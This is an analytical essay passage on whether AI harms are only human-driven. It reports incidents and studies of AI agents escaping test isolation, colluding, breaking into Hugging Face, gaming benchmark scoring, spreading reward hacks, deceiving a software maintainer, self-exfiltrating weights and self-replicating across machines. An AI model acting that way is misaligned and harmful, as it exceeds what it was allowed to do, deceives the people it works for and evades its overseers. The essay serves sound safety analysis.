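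Another problem with the premise is that a harm can escape human direction without anything else directing it. In 2007, for example, foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a research site at Pirbright in England, probably through damaged drains, and infected cattle on nearby farms. People had grown the virus and neglected the drains, but no one directed it to any particular herd. The virus has no aims, so it did not direct itself either.

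The argument seems convincing because "human-driven" has two meanings. If it means that the harm would not have happened without people, the second premise is true but the conclusion is trivial, since a burglary would not have happened without the burglar's parents either. If it means that people chose the harm or steered towards it, the conclusion would be important, but the mink and the virus show that the second premise is false.

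Lawyers have long had to decide when a later event, rather than a person's earlier act, counts as the cause of a harm. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré discussed a well-known example in *Causation in the Law* (1959). A man drops a lit cigarette in dry bracken. If an ordinary breeze spreads the fire to a forest, he caused the forest fire. But if the flames are dying out and a stranger deliberately pours petrol on them, the stranger caused the forest fire. A free, deliberate and informed act by another person, which lawyers call an intervening cause, usually breaks the chain of causes.

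An AI agent falls somewhere between a natural force, such as a breeze, and a stranger who intervenes. Unlike a breeze, it can select a means and look for a better one. But no court treats it as a person whose free choice could relieve its owner of blame. If only a person's act can break the chain of causation, then harm from an AI always traces back to a human, however independently the system behaved. That rule settles who must answer for the harm but doesn't describe how the harm came about.

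This suggests that the argument's defenders can best repair it by replacing the second premise with the claim that people are responsible for whatever they launch. They can then conclude that people are responsible for every AI harm. English law already allows people to be responsible for harm they did not direct. In 1962, boys from a youth detention centre were on an island with three officers. After the officers went to bed, the boys slipped away, took a boat and damaged a yacht. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), the House of Lords held that the Home Office could owe the yacht's owner a duty of care, even though the boys had chosen to take the boat and no officer wanted them to.

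The repaired argument is much stronger, and it guards against companies blaming their own products for disasters. However, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that the makers of machines that learn cannot always predict or control what those machines will do, so it may be unfair to blame them in the usual way. Rules that make owners pay without proof of fault could fill much of that gap. But even if they fill all of it, the repaired conclusion no longer supports the claim that AI only amplifies, just as knowing that the officers owed a duty to the yacht's owner would not have helped anyone predict which boat the boys would take.

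### An espionage campaign with people in charge

AI can do most of the work in an attack without directing it. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's Claude model to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology firms, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and confirmed that a handful of the break-ins had succeeded. It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, sometimes performing several operations a second, faster than any human team could.

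The human operators chose every target and approved the important transitions: from studying a target to attacking it, from finding passwords to using them, and from gathering data to taking it away. In one example from Anthropic, Claude worked for one to four hours, then an operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

People had clearly asked for the harm, so the campaign fails the request test. It also fails the stopping test, since the operators could have called off the attack whenever Claude reported its results. Claude did adapt its methods to what it found, but it did so for the operators, as they wanted. Because Claude's training discourages it from taking part in attacks, the operators had to deceive it by pretending to work for legitimate security firms and describing the work as defensive testing.

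This was amplification on a large scale. The share of the work that a machine does is therefore a poor measure of who directs the harm, much as soldiers do nearly all the fighting in a war that politicians started. Still, a person's approval means less if they cannot check the work they are approving. An operator with two minutes to judge four hours of work has to trust most of it, and in this campaign that trust was often misplaced. Anthropic found that Claude exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work. In 2025 the company regarded this unreliability as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

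### The break-in at Hugging Face

Eight months after Anthropic's disclosure, AI agents attacked a company that no person had chosen as a target. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its unreleased and released models could attack software. The test, ExploitGym, gives a model a program with a known weakness, which the model must use to retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof that it succeeded. OpenAI (2026) explained in its first disclosure that it had deliberately reduced the safeguards to measure the most the models could do.

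The isolation that should have kept the agents off the internet failed, and they went on to break into Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. They ran their own programs on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. They also reached parts of OpenAI's research systems.

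The most detailed outside account comes from three researchers at METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reported that about 1,200 agents had found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI meant to keep them apart. They sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on sale.

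#### What nobody asked for

OpenAI's instructions told each agent to use only the specified weakness and warned that other methods would fail. Nobody asked the agents to work together, go online or enter another company's systems. Many agents recognized this in their written reasoning. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Wijk and colleagues found no case in which an agent concluded that the attack on Hugging Face was part of its task.

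Some requests came from other agents rather than from people. One agent took over the notes of another that was about to run out of time, then handed out hundreds of assignments. Of 100 sampled agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment, 25 gave an assignment from another agent as one of their reasons. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised programs at Hugging Face, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO".

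OpenAI's training may have encouraged such behaviour, but the company did not ask for it. OpenAI found that agents in an earlier training run had received rewards after getting round their restrictions, and that this may have strengthened the habit. It also trains some agents to cooperate. A sceptic could call this training an indirect request, but a reward for finishing a task is not a request for every way of finishing it. Similarly, an owner who carelessly lets a dog steal a roast from the kitchen table helps teach it to steal again without asking it to.

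#### Who noticed, and when

The result of the stopping test is less clear because people saw parts of the problem early. The table combines dates from OpenAI, Axios, and Wijk and colleagues.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent used an improvised message board, and some agents reached the internet | An internal OpenAI team |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity | On-call staff, who let the test go on |
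| 4–5 July | The agents' heavy activity caused an outage | OpenAI's security team, which repaired the system and erased the messages |
| 8 July | Agents in new tests set up another message board | Nobody at OpenAI |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which cut off their access |
| 19–20 July | Agents took control of part of OpenAI's research systems | OpenAI, which then linked its models to the break-in |

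When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, it knew that an AI agent was responsible but did not know which model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised that the agents were its own. The agents carried out about 17,600 actions in two and a half days.

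A person could have stopped the attack, but nobody with the authority to do so understood what was happening. OpenAI already had a system that monitors models' written reasoning, but was not running it on these tests. When the company later ran the current version on the records, it found that the system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI was careless, but it did not approve the attack. The decision on 27 June comes closest to approval, but it concerned activity inside OpenAI, two weeks before any agent entered Hugging Face's servers.

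The agents did not make up for the lack of human attention. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 records for agents that considered warning a person. They found three to six, none of which gave a warning. One agent noticed a serious breach and considered reporting it, but saw no user to tell.

#### How the agents responded to obstacles

The benchmark's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Many agents with such a task looked for another way to get a passing score instead of giving up.

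The AI systems worked out the hidden answers within hours. But after reading the research paper on ExploitGym, they came to believe that the scoring program would also check how they had found each answer, so they tried to change the target programs, the scoring and the records of their own work. When none of this succeeded, they targeted Hugging Face, mostly to learn how the scoring worked, though many also wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how answers were found, so they could have submitted theirs on the first day and passed.

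The agents did not behave like a malfunctioning system. They tried one method after another for days to get the same result, and some gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn from the attempt. They also adapted to OpenAI's repairs, though in a limited sense. The agents that set up a new message board on 8 July were new runs, and the repair had erased the old messages, so they were not resuming an old plan. They found a similar solution because they had similar training and faced a similar problem.

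It is less clear how the agents would have responded to determined resistance. After Hugging Face revoked their access on 13 July, some of the remaining agents noted that their passwords no longer worked and waited. But most of the leading agents had stopped a day earlier, probably because some outside process shut them down, so this was a weak test of their persistence.

Some agents refused to take part. A few left the message board after reading what the others were doing, and one vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data. But more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board when the attack began soon joined it.

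Wijk and colleagues had six days on OpenAI's premises to examine far more text than three people could read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although agents running the same model had taken part in the attack. They warn that the model made mistakes, tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it studied, and could have misled them without their noticing. OpenAI also chose the dates they examined and could remove confidential details from their report. The counts and motives they report are therefore less certain than the main events, which Hugging Face and OpenAI reconstructed separately.

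### Poor isolation or a self-directed system

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and said the agents had taken "dangerous actions that no human directed". It blamed the models' tendency to cheat for rewards, persist at impossible tasks, communicate without authorisation and adopt one another's goals. It also blamed itself for leaving its usual safeguards off.

Nobody who studied the incident closely seems to have found malice. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious as it explored what it could do. His description fits a self-directed system with a harmless goal, but Hugging Face had to deal with the intrusion whatever the agent's motive.

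Outside experts disagreed about how alarming the incident was. In ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026), Nate Soares, co-author of a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, took it as a warning not to make AI any smarter. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, was calmer, pointing out that people have attacked computers for as long as the internet has existed and that models able to attack can also help defenders. He also noted that stories about dangerous models suit a company that needs to raise money, because investors take them as a sign that the models are powerful. This is a good reason to be wary of OpenAI's tone, but the attack was not a marketing story, since Hugging Face had reported the intrusion before OpenAI admitted its part in it.

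Others found the result unsurprising because people had switched off safeguards and told the models to hack. More than one organisation had also left security gaps. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left a system exposed to anyone on the internet, and the agents used it as a base. On this reading, the incident was an ordinary security failure in which a company ran dangerous software in a weak container and ignored the warnings, and the software got out.

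The objection is right that the agents could not have reached Hugging Face if the isolation had held, and better isolation is probably the quickest remedy. But weak isolation alone does not explain why they went there. A chess program in the same container would have kept playing chess, and some of the agents turned back. OpenAI's later experiments suggest that both the set-up and the system's own choices matter. When OpenAI gave a model the normal ChatGPT instructions and controls, the model's tendency to break into infrastructure during the same test could fall more than a hundredfold. People's choices about the set-up thus had a very large effect on how often the system chose a harmful step, but the system still made that choice.

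Incidents at Anthropic help to separate human error from the models' own behavior as causes of harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. Human error explains more here than it does at Hugging Face, because Claude was attacking what it had been led to treat as a practice target. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the company's recent incidents only partly to poor security. It also blames the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

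In another case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 model internet access for a test, so no failure of isolation was to blame. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the agent tried to get harmful code into a real software project and invented identities to win the approval of one of the people who ran it. When a bystander warned that the code was malicious, the agent denied it, made its earlier work look innocent and used a second account to vouch for itself. This is a clearer case of adaptation than anything at Hugging Face, because the obstacle was a person who had understood what was happening and objected.

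Defenders of the strong amplifier claim can still say that human mistakes, above all the missed warnings, drove the harm in the Hugging Face incident. In the earlier equation for a germ attack, the damage would then count under careless operators and not under *a*, the harm that remains when nobody is malicious or careless. The incident does not refute that position, because people were plainly careless. But "drove" then means only that people failed to prevent the harm, and in that sense the sleeping officers also drove the boys' theft of the yacht.

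A description that includes both the mistake and the system's own choices is more useful for choosing safeguards. Checking users would not have helped, because the user was OpenAI's own testing team and its request was legitimate. Stronger isolation, monitoring the agents' reasoning, and training them to stop when a task is impossible would each have addressed part of the problem. OpenAI says it is working on all three.

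### How dangerous self-direction is so far

An AI system can direct a harm without being able to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models were unlikely to have strong abilities to act in secret, and that severe hidden misalignment across all their behaviour was very unlikely. It also acknowledges that this could be wrong, because the models might be better at acting in secret or recognise tests more often than the company believes, and their abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as they grow larger.

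Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned Anthropic models was low as of July 2026, but they attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to Anthropic's safeguards or its efforts to give the models good aims. They thought the company's evidence was far from enough to rule out misalignment with confidence, and they doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing.

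The reason for the low estimate matters as much as the estimate, because a model that is safe because its aims are good may stay safe as it becomes more capable, while one that is safe because it cannot yet do enough damage loses some of that protection with each improvement. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) likewise judged that using Anthropic's July models to automate research posed a low catastrophic risk. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

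## When a harm spreads without anyone spreading it

The hospital agent did its damage from one place, so switching it off would have stopped the damage. Switching off one instance of a self-propagating hazard achieves much less if it has already produced others, because each of those can produce more. Leaflets from a printing press, by contrast, cannot print more leaflets, so the supply ends when the press stops.

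Epidemiologists use the reproduction number, R, to measure how readily something spreads. R is the average number of new instances that one instance produces before it is lost. An instance may be an infected person, an animal or a running copy of a program. It is lost when the patient recovers, the animal dies or an engineer wipes the computer.

### Hazards that run out and hazards that multiply

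If a lorry spills a tonne of chlorine, the gas is dangerous until it disperses. The gas doesn't multiply, so the amount released limits the damage. Half a tonne would do roughly half the harm.

The amount released matters much less when a hazard multiplies. Suppose R is 2 and one instance escapes. It produces two, those produce four, and the twentieth generation has 2²⁰ members, about a million. If a thousand instances had escaped instead, the tenth generation would have passed a million, so a release a thousand times larger puts the hazard only ten generations ahead. Partial clean-ups also achieve less. Destroying half of a population that doubles every generation sets it back by only one generation, whereas removing half of a chlorine spill halves the danger.

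Two outbreaks with the same R can leave very different amounts of time to respond, because R does not measure how long each generation lasts. Twenty generations take 20 months if each lasts a month, and 20 minutes if each lasts a minute.

No population doubles forever, because it runs out of new hosts. If R starts at 2 and half of the possible hosts are already infected, half of the attempts to spread fail and R falls to about 1. Vaccination and software patches lower R in a similar way, by removing possible hosts in advance. So R depends on the surroundings as well as the hazard, and the same organism or program can have an R of 3 in one place and 0.3 in another.

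### Why many outbreaks end by themselves

When R is below 1, each generation is on average smaller than the last, and the outbreak ends. One introduction leads to an expected total, including itself, of

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

That comes to 2 cases if R is 0.5, 10 if it is 0.9 and 100 if it is 0.99. A hazard just below the threshold can therefore do considerable damage before it disappears, and a small change in its surroundings could push it over.

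An R above 1 makes growth possible but does not guarantee it, because R is an average and the first few instances may produce fewer new ones than that. Suppose R is 1.5 and the number of new instances each one produces follows a Poisson distribution, as is usual when there are many independent chances to spread and each is unlikely to succeed. The first instance then has a 22% chance of producing none, and even if it produces one or two, those may also fail to spread.

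To find the overall chance of failure, let q be the probability that the line descending from one instance eventually dies out. If an instance produces k others, all k of their lines must die out too, which has probability qᵏ. Averaging this over the possible values of k gives

q = e^(−R(1 − q))

When R is 1.5, the solution is about 0.42. (The equation also has the solution q = 1, but the smaller one is correct when R is above 1.) So about 42% of single introductions fail even though each instance more than replaces itself on average. The figure falls to 20% when R is 2 and 6% when R is 3.

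One failed release is therefore weak evidence that a hazard cannot spread. With an R of 1.5, five separate introductions would all fail only about 1% of the time. Luck matters less once a population has begun to grow. If ten instances exist, the chance that all ten lines die out is about one in 6,000. This calculation assumes that each instance reproduces independently. Animals that have to find a mate, for example, do not, and they may have a critical population size below which their numbers shrink.

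### Three computer worms

This arithmetic does not depend on the hazard's goals. A computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine over a network, can spread very well without having any.

Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released one of the first internet worms in November 1988. According to the appeal court in *United States v. Morris* (1991), he wanted to show that network security was poor, and he meant the program to spread without disrupting anything. He limited how often it would copy itself to a machine that already had a copy, but the limit was far too loose, and copies piled up until computers at universities and military sites slowed down or crashed. A common but rough estimate is that the worm reached 6,000 machines, a tenth of the internet at the time. Morris and a friend sent out an anonymous message explaining how to stop it,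 but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late. The courts held Morris responsible, and he had certainly been reckless, but within hours of releasing the worm he could not control it.

In *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), David Moore, Vern Paxson and colleagues found that the number of machines infected by the Slammer worm doubled about every 8.5 seconds during its first minute, on 25 January 2003. Growth soon slowed because the copies used up the network capacity they needed to spread, but the worm still reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. It infected at least 75,000 machines in total. Slammer contained no instructions to destroy anything, but its traffic alone put cash machines out of service and caused flight cancellations. Microsoft had published a patch six months earlier, but once the worm was spreading, nobody could have installed it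 on thousands of machines within ten minutes.

The people who launched NotPetya in June 2017 did intend harm. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military, which had a clear target in Ukraine, and the program started out in Ukrainian firms' accounting software. It then spread to the Danish shipping company Maersk, the American drug maker Merck and even Russia's state-controlled oil company Rosneft. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard et al., 2026) puts the damage at more than $10 billion worldwide.

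The intention behind the NotPetya attack explains the losses in Ukraine well but does little to explain those at Rosneft. Once NotPetya was spreading, arresting the attackers or changing their minds would not have saved Maersk. The program was therefore an autonomous hazard, even though people had launched it as a weapon.

### Combining self-direction and self-propagation

The two properties give four combinations.

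| | Does not propagate itself | Propagates itself |
|---|---|---|
| **Does not direct itself** | The AI model in the water attack | Slammer |
| **Directs itself** | The hospital agent | Mink freed from a fur farm |

The police could have ended the water attack by arresting the man with the grudge. Arresting the hospital manager would not have stopped the agent, but somebody could have switched it off. The Slammer worm had no single off switch, but it always behaved the same way, so one patch protected a machine from every copy.

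Mink are harder to control because they both breed and change their behavior. A trapper who misses one breeding pair may have to start again, and the survivors may be the animals that avoid traps. The clearest examples of this combination are still biological, and researchers have mostly tested AI systems for the two properties separately.

### What can spread among AI systems

At least three things can spread from one AI system to another. The first is a copy of the model, running on another computer. The second is an instruction, meaning text that leads the agent reading it to act in some way and pass the text on. The third is a behaviour, which other agents may pick up by observing it.

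Models, instructions and behaviours have very different requirements for spreading. The files for one of the models in the self-copying tests below take up about 119 gigabytes, and only a powerful computer can run them. An instruction may be a few sentences long and needs only an agent that will follow it. A behaviour can spread without any message, because one agent's finished work can serve as an example to the next. Wiping a computer removes its copy of a model, but not an instruction that other agents have already saved in their notes.

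In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) set six agents to work on a shared coding project and gave one of them a belief along with instructions to spread it. Two of the beliefs they tested were fairly harmless, such as a deep concern for whales, and the others were harmful, such as the view that AI systems should dominate people. To find wording that spread well, the researchers had another model rewrite the instructions over several generations and kept the most successful versions. They counted an agent as infected only if, at the end, its own memory file clearly promoted the belief.

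In one trial, agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 turned from their coding to a project for preserving whale sounds. The harmful beliefs generally spread less well. Belief in AI supremacy spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash and two Chinese models, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Beliefs also tended to die out when the first agent could reach only one other, which then had to pass them on. A short warning about self-spreading ideas in an agent's instructions made the agent almost immune. Papadopoulos and colleagues concluded that the risk is "real but currently limited". Their results support this, because the instructions spread without further help, but only after deliberate selection, and the warning usually brought R close to zero.

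### How cheating spread between agents

In the Hugging Face incident, agents took up one another's methods as well as assignments. It is hard to tell from such a case whether they copied each other or arrived at the same idea separately. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used experiments to separate these two explanations.

Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and six leading models, and registered the plans in advance. Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests for its code. One test contained a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Vaid instructed the agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An agent counted as cheating if it tailored its code to pass the faulty test.

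Agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. Vaid then put them in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of each member's code from the previous round and whether the system had accepted it. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% cheated. The cause was apparently one sentence in the team instructions, which told agents that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests. When Vaid gave the same sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams whose instructions left it out.

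After that, cheating spread by example. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. One example was often enough:

| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in the record | Cheated after one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% |

Catching and rejecting the cheat only partly stopped it from spreading. When agents saw a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance, the share that copied it fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record copied it.

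Vaid offers two explanations. Acceptance may work as permission, which would explain why agents copied accepted cheats much more often than rejected ones. The record also shows agents a method that works, which would explain why so many copied rejected cheats too. If permission were the whole problem, rejecting cheats would solve it, but if the method matters as well, rejected cheats may also need to be removed from the record. Vaid has not yet tested removing them.

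To test how far cheating could spread from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without any label. In each network, one agent was assigned to cheat in every round and 64 others were assigned to be honest. On the first of two problems, the share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, or by about 40% a round. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Some agents cheated before any neighbour had, so copying was not the only cause. A separate experiment showed that seeing honest teammates fail could also lead agents to cheat.

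On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. The models, rules and kind of network were the same as on the first problem, where the outbreak grew, so changing the task was enough to prevent one. An R measured on one kind of task may therefore be a poor guide to R on another.

Early warnings also made a large difference. In teams where the cheat had no label, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning from an honest teammate reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% still cheated after a warning.

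Cheating also carried over to new problems through an agent's memory. When given a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so restarting agents may remove most of the effect.

The models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. This result may not hold elsewhere, since Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the 17 experiments, used a single model in 14 of them, and set only programming problems with one faulty test. The study is strong evidence that a behaviour can spread between agents without anyone trying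 to spread it, but it gives little idea of how often this happens in ordinary work.

### Tests of whether AI systems can copy themselves

A working copy of an AI agent needs the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. It also needs software to run the model, a program that gives the model tools and a goal, and a computer powerful enough to run everything. Since before 2024, researchers have tested whether AI systems can assemble these parts, but the tests differ in how much the system had to copy and how much help it received.

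#### Copying with the door open

In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) at Fudan University in Shanghai reported the first complete successes at self-replication. They told agents running two freely available models to replicate themselves on the computer they were already using. The Llama 3.1 70B agent succeeded in 5 of 10 trials and the Qwen2.5 72B agent in 9 of 10. Neither ever refused, though in one failed trial an agent shut down its own model by mistake. The agents had to work out the procedure themselves, but they had access to all the files, and no security measures blocked them.

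The result attracted attention because OpenAI and Google had recently reported that their own, more capable models could not replicate themselves. It is now mainly of historical interest, because the two models tested are long out of date and starting a second copy of a program on the same computer is a modest achievement by the standard of later tests.

*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) widened the test to 32 models. An agent now had to set up its copy in a separate computing environment. The researchers supplied the login details but left out some of the software the copy would need. Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once in ten trials, and the best two succeeded in 70% of trials. One successful model, with about 14 billion weights, could run on a good home computer and succeeded in 30%.

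In one further trial, the researchers asked an agent to keep its system running and preserve its work during an upgrade, without mentioning replication in the task. According to a file, the old version would be shut down for good because it might replicate. The agent copied the old version to another server. This result is more interesting than those of the assigned tests, but Pan and colleagues present it as a single case, and asking an agent to preserve running work is fairly close to asking it to make a copy.

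#### Testing the parts

*RepliBench* (Black and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, tested four groups of skills separately rather than asking for a complete copy: obtaining resources, getting a model's weights out, setting up the model on new computers, and keeping it running there. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 families of tasks.

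That standard is lower than it sounds, because an agent that succeeds in only one attempt in 15 has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten. The skills also have to work together. If a complete copy required four steps and each succeeded half of the time, only one attempt in 16 would succeed. *RepliBench* showed that many of the parts existed in 2025, but it did not consider the models of the time a credible threat.

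#### Copying without being told to

A system that can copy itself may not be inclined to do so. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, a 2025 study at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested 21 models for this inclination. They gave each agent a job on a cluster, a group of computers that software manages together, and never told it to replicate. They ran ten trials of each model in each of two situations.

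In one scenario, the agent had to keep a service running smoothly as demand rose. The normal solution is to start more instances of the service, so Zhang and colleagues counted how often an agent started more than it needed. Agents running Qwen2.5 72B and Claude Sonnet 4 both started new instances in every trial, but the Qwen agent always started too many and the Claude agent never did. A high rate of successful copying is therefore a poor measure of danger.

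The researchers then told some agents that they could not use any of the cluster's resources. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped making copies, and OpenAI's o4-mini went from copying in 90% of trials to 20%. But one version of Qwen3 32B still made copies in 90% of trials.

In the other situation, the agent had to keep a service available while an automatic process kept shutting down its instances. The only lasting solution was to set up a separate service that the process did not control. Zhang and colleagues call this an escape. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did it in 70% of trials. Claude Sonnet 4 did it in 40% and started too many instances in 90%, though it had never started too many in the first situation.

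Version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same shutdown test. Most of the 21 models started at least one new instance, but only seven set up a separate service. Agents running Qwen2.5 72B, for example, kept adding instances to the service that was being shut down. Gemini 2.5 Flash started the most instances of any model but escaped in only 20% of trials. These results do not independently confirm the earlier ones, because the two papers share authors and almost all of the figures. The papers label two rows of results with opposite versions of Qwen3 32B, and the risk scores that Zhang and colleagues calculated fit the later paper's labels.

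These tests are closer to ordinary work than tests that order a model to replicate, but the word "escape" overstates what they show about self-propagation. The agents had permission to manage the cluster, and its software did the copying. The commercial models ran on their developers' own computers, so a new instance of Claude's service still depended on Anthropic, which could have switched off every instance at once. It is also debatable whether the agents acted without a request, because they were instructed to take appropriate measures to keep the service available, and in the shutdown test only a separate service would do that.

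#### Copying onto machines that the agent had to break into

The AI safety organisation Palisade Research removed some of this help in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). The researchers told agents to break into a named computer and set up a working copy of a model there, and the agents had to work out the rest. The target had one deliberate weakness and no other defences. An attempt succeeded if the new copy answered questions.

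| Model | Weights it copied | Success, leaving out refusals | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5 122B | 6% | 0 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5 122B | 16% | 6 of 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5 122B | 81% | 4 of 40 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5 122B | 0% | 3 of 50 |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5 122B | 0% | 42 of 127 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5 122B | 33% | 46 of 82 |
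| Qwen3.5 122B | Its own | 19% | 77 of 124 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | Its own | 0% | 1 of 26 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | Its own | 13% | 0 of 31 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | Its own | 33% | 11 of 59 |

Each model family improved sharply, one of them from 6% to 81% in nine months. But the Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed a copy of Qwen3.5 122B instead of copying themselves. The highest rate of actual self-copying was 33%, by Qwen3.6 27B, a small model that runs on one powerful graphics processor.

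Air and colleagues also tested whether the copies could make further copies, which matters more for self-propagation than the first step. Again excluding refusals, Qwen3.5 122B succeeded in 19% of first steps, and its copies succeeded in 9% of second steps and 6% of third steps. In a separate demonstration, the researchers gave Qwen3.6 27B a single instruction on a computer in Canada. It copied itself to the United States, then Finland, then India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Nobody intervened until the researchers ended the experiment.

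In June 2026, Guan and colleagues studied a larger outbreak by releasing a worm built around a freely available model on an isolated network of 33 machines, all with deliberate weaknesses. In 15 runs of seven days each, it reached an average of 20.4 machines, and the longest chain of infections had seven generations. Slammer depended on a single flaw, so one repair was enough to stop it. That would not have worked on this worm, because it used a different approach for each machine and sometimes changed its own code after a failure.

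Most of these copies did not include the model, however. To save equipment, the researchers ran it on shared processors, and only the program that used it spread. In a separate test, the worm installed the model on a new machine in 69% of 32 attempts. The worm also spread because its makers had designed it to. It adapted as the hospital agent did, but people had requested the harmful steps, so it belongs with Slammer in the table of four combinations, not with the mink.

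### Assigned tasks and weak defences

Sceptics can fairly object that most of these systems copied themselves because researchers told them to, on machines the researchers had made easy to enter. This is weak evidence that the systems would copy themselves without being told to, or that they could break into well-secured machines.

In 2024, Pan and colleagues responded to the point about assigned tasks. They argued that malicious people could give the same order, or hide it in a document that an agent reads, and that a safety test should look for the most a system can do. Air and colleagues likewise distinguish capability from propensity, which is whether a system tends to replicate unasked, and say they measured only capability.

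The evidence is mixed on whether AI models tend to copy themselves without being told to. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Claude 3 Opus, after training on documents saying it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests, took an opportunity to copy its own weights in 35 to 80% of trials. Without that training, the figure was 0.5%. Air and colleagues also report that the UK AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts in its tests, although the success rate of models told to replicate rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

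The fact that the models were told to spread is a strong objection to any claim that current models want to, but they can self-propagate without wanting to. NotPetya's creators also told it to spread, and it was self-propagating because the thousandth copy needed no more help than the first. In Palisade's demonstration, nobody helped the copies in Finland or India. Testing a system on an assigned task doesn't settle whether it directs itself, but it gives considerable evidence about whether the system could keep spreading after somebody launched it.

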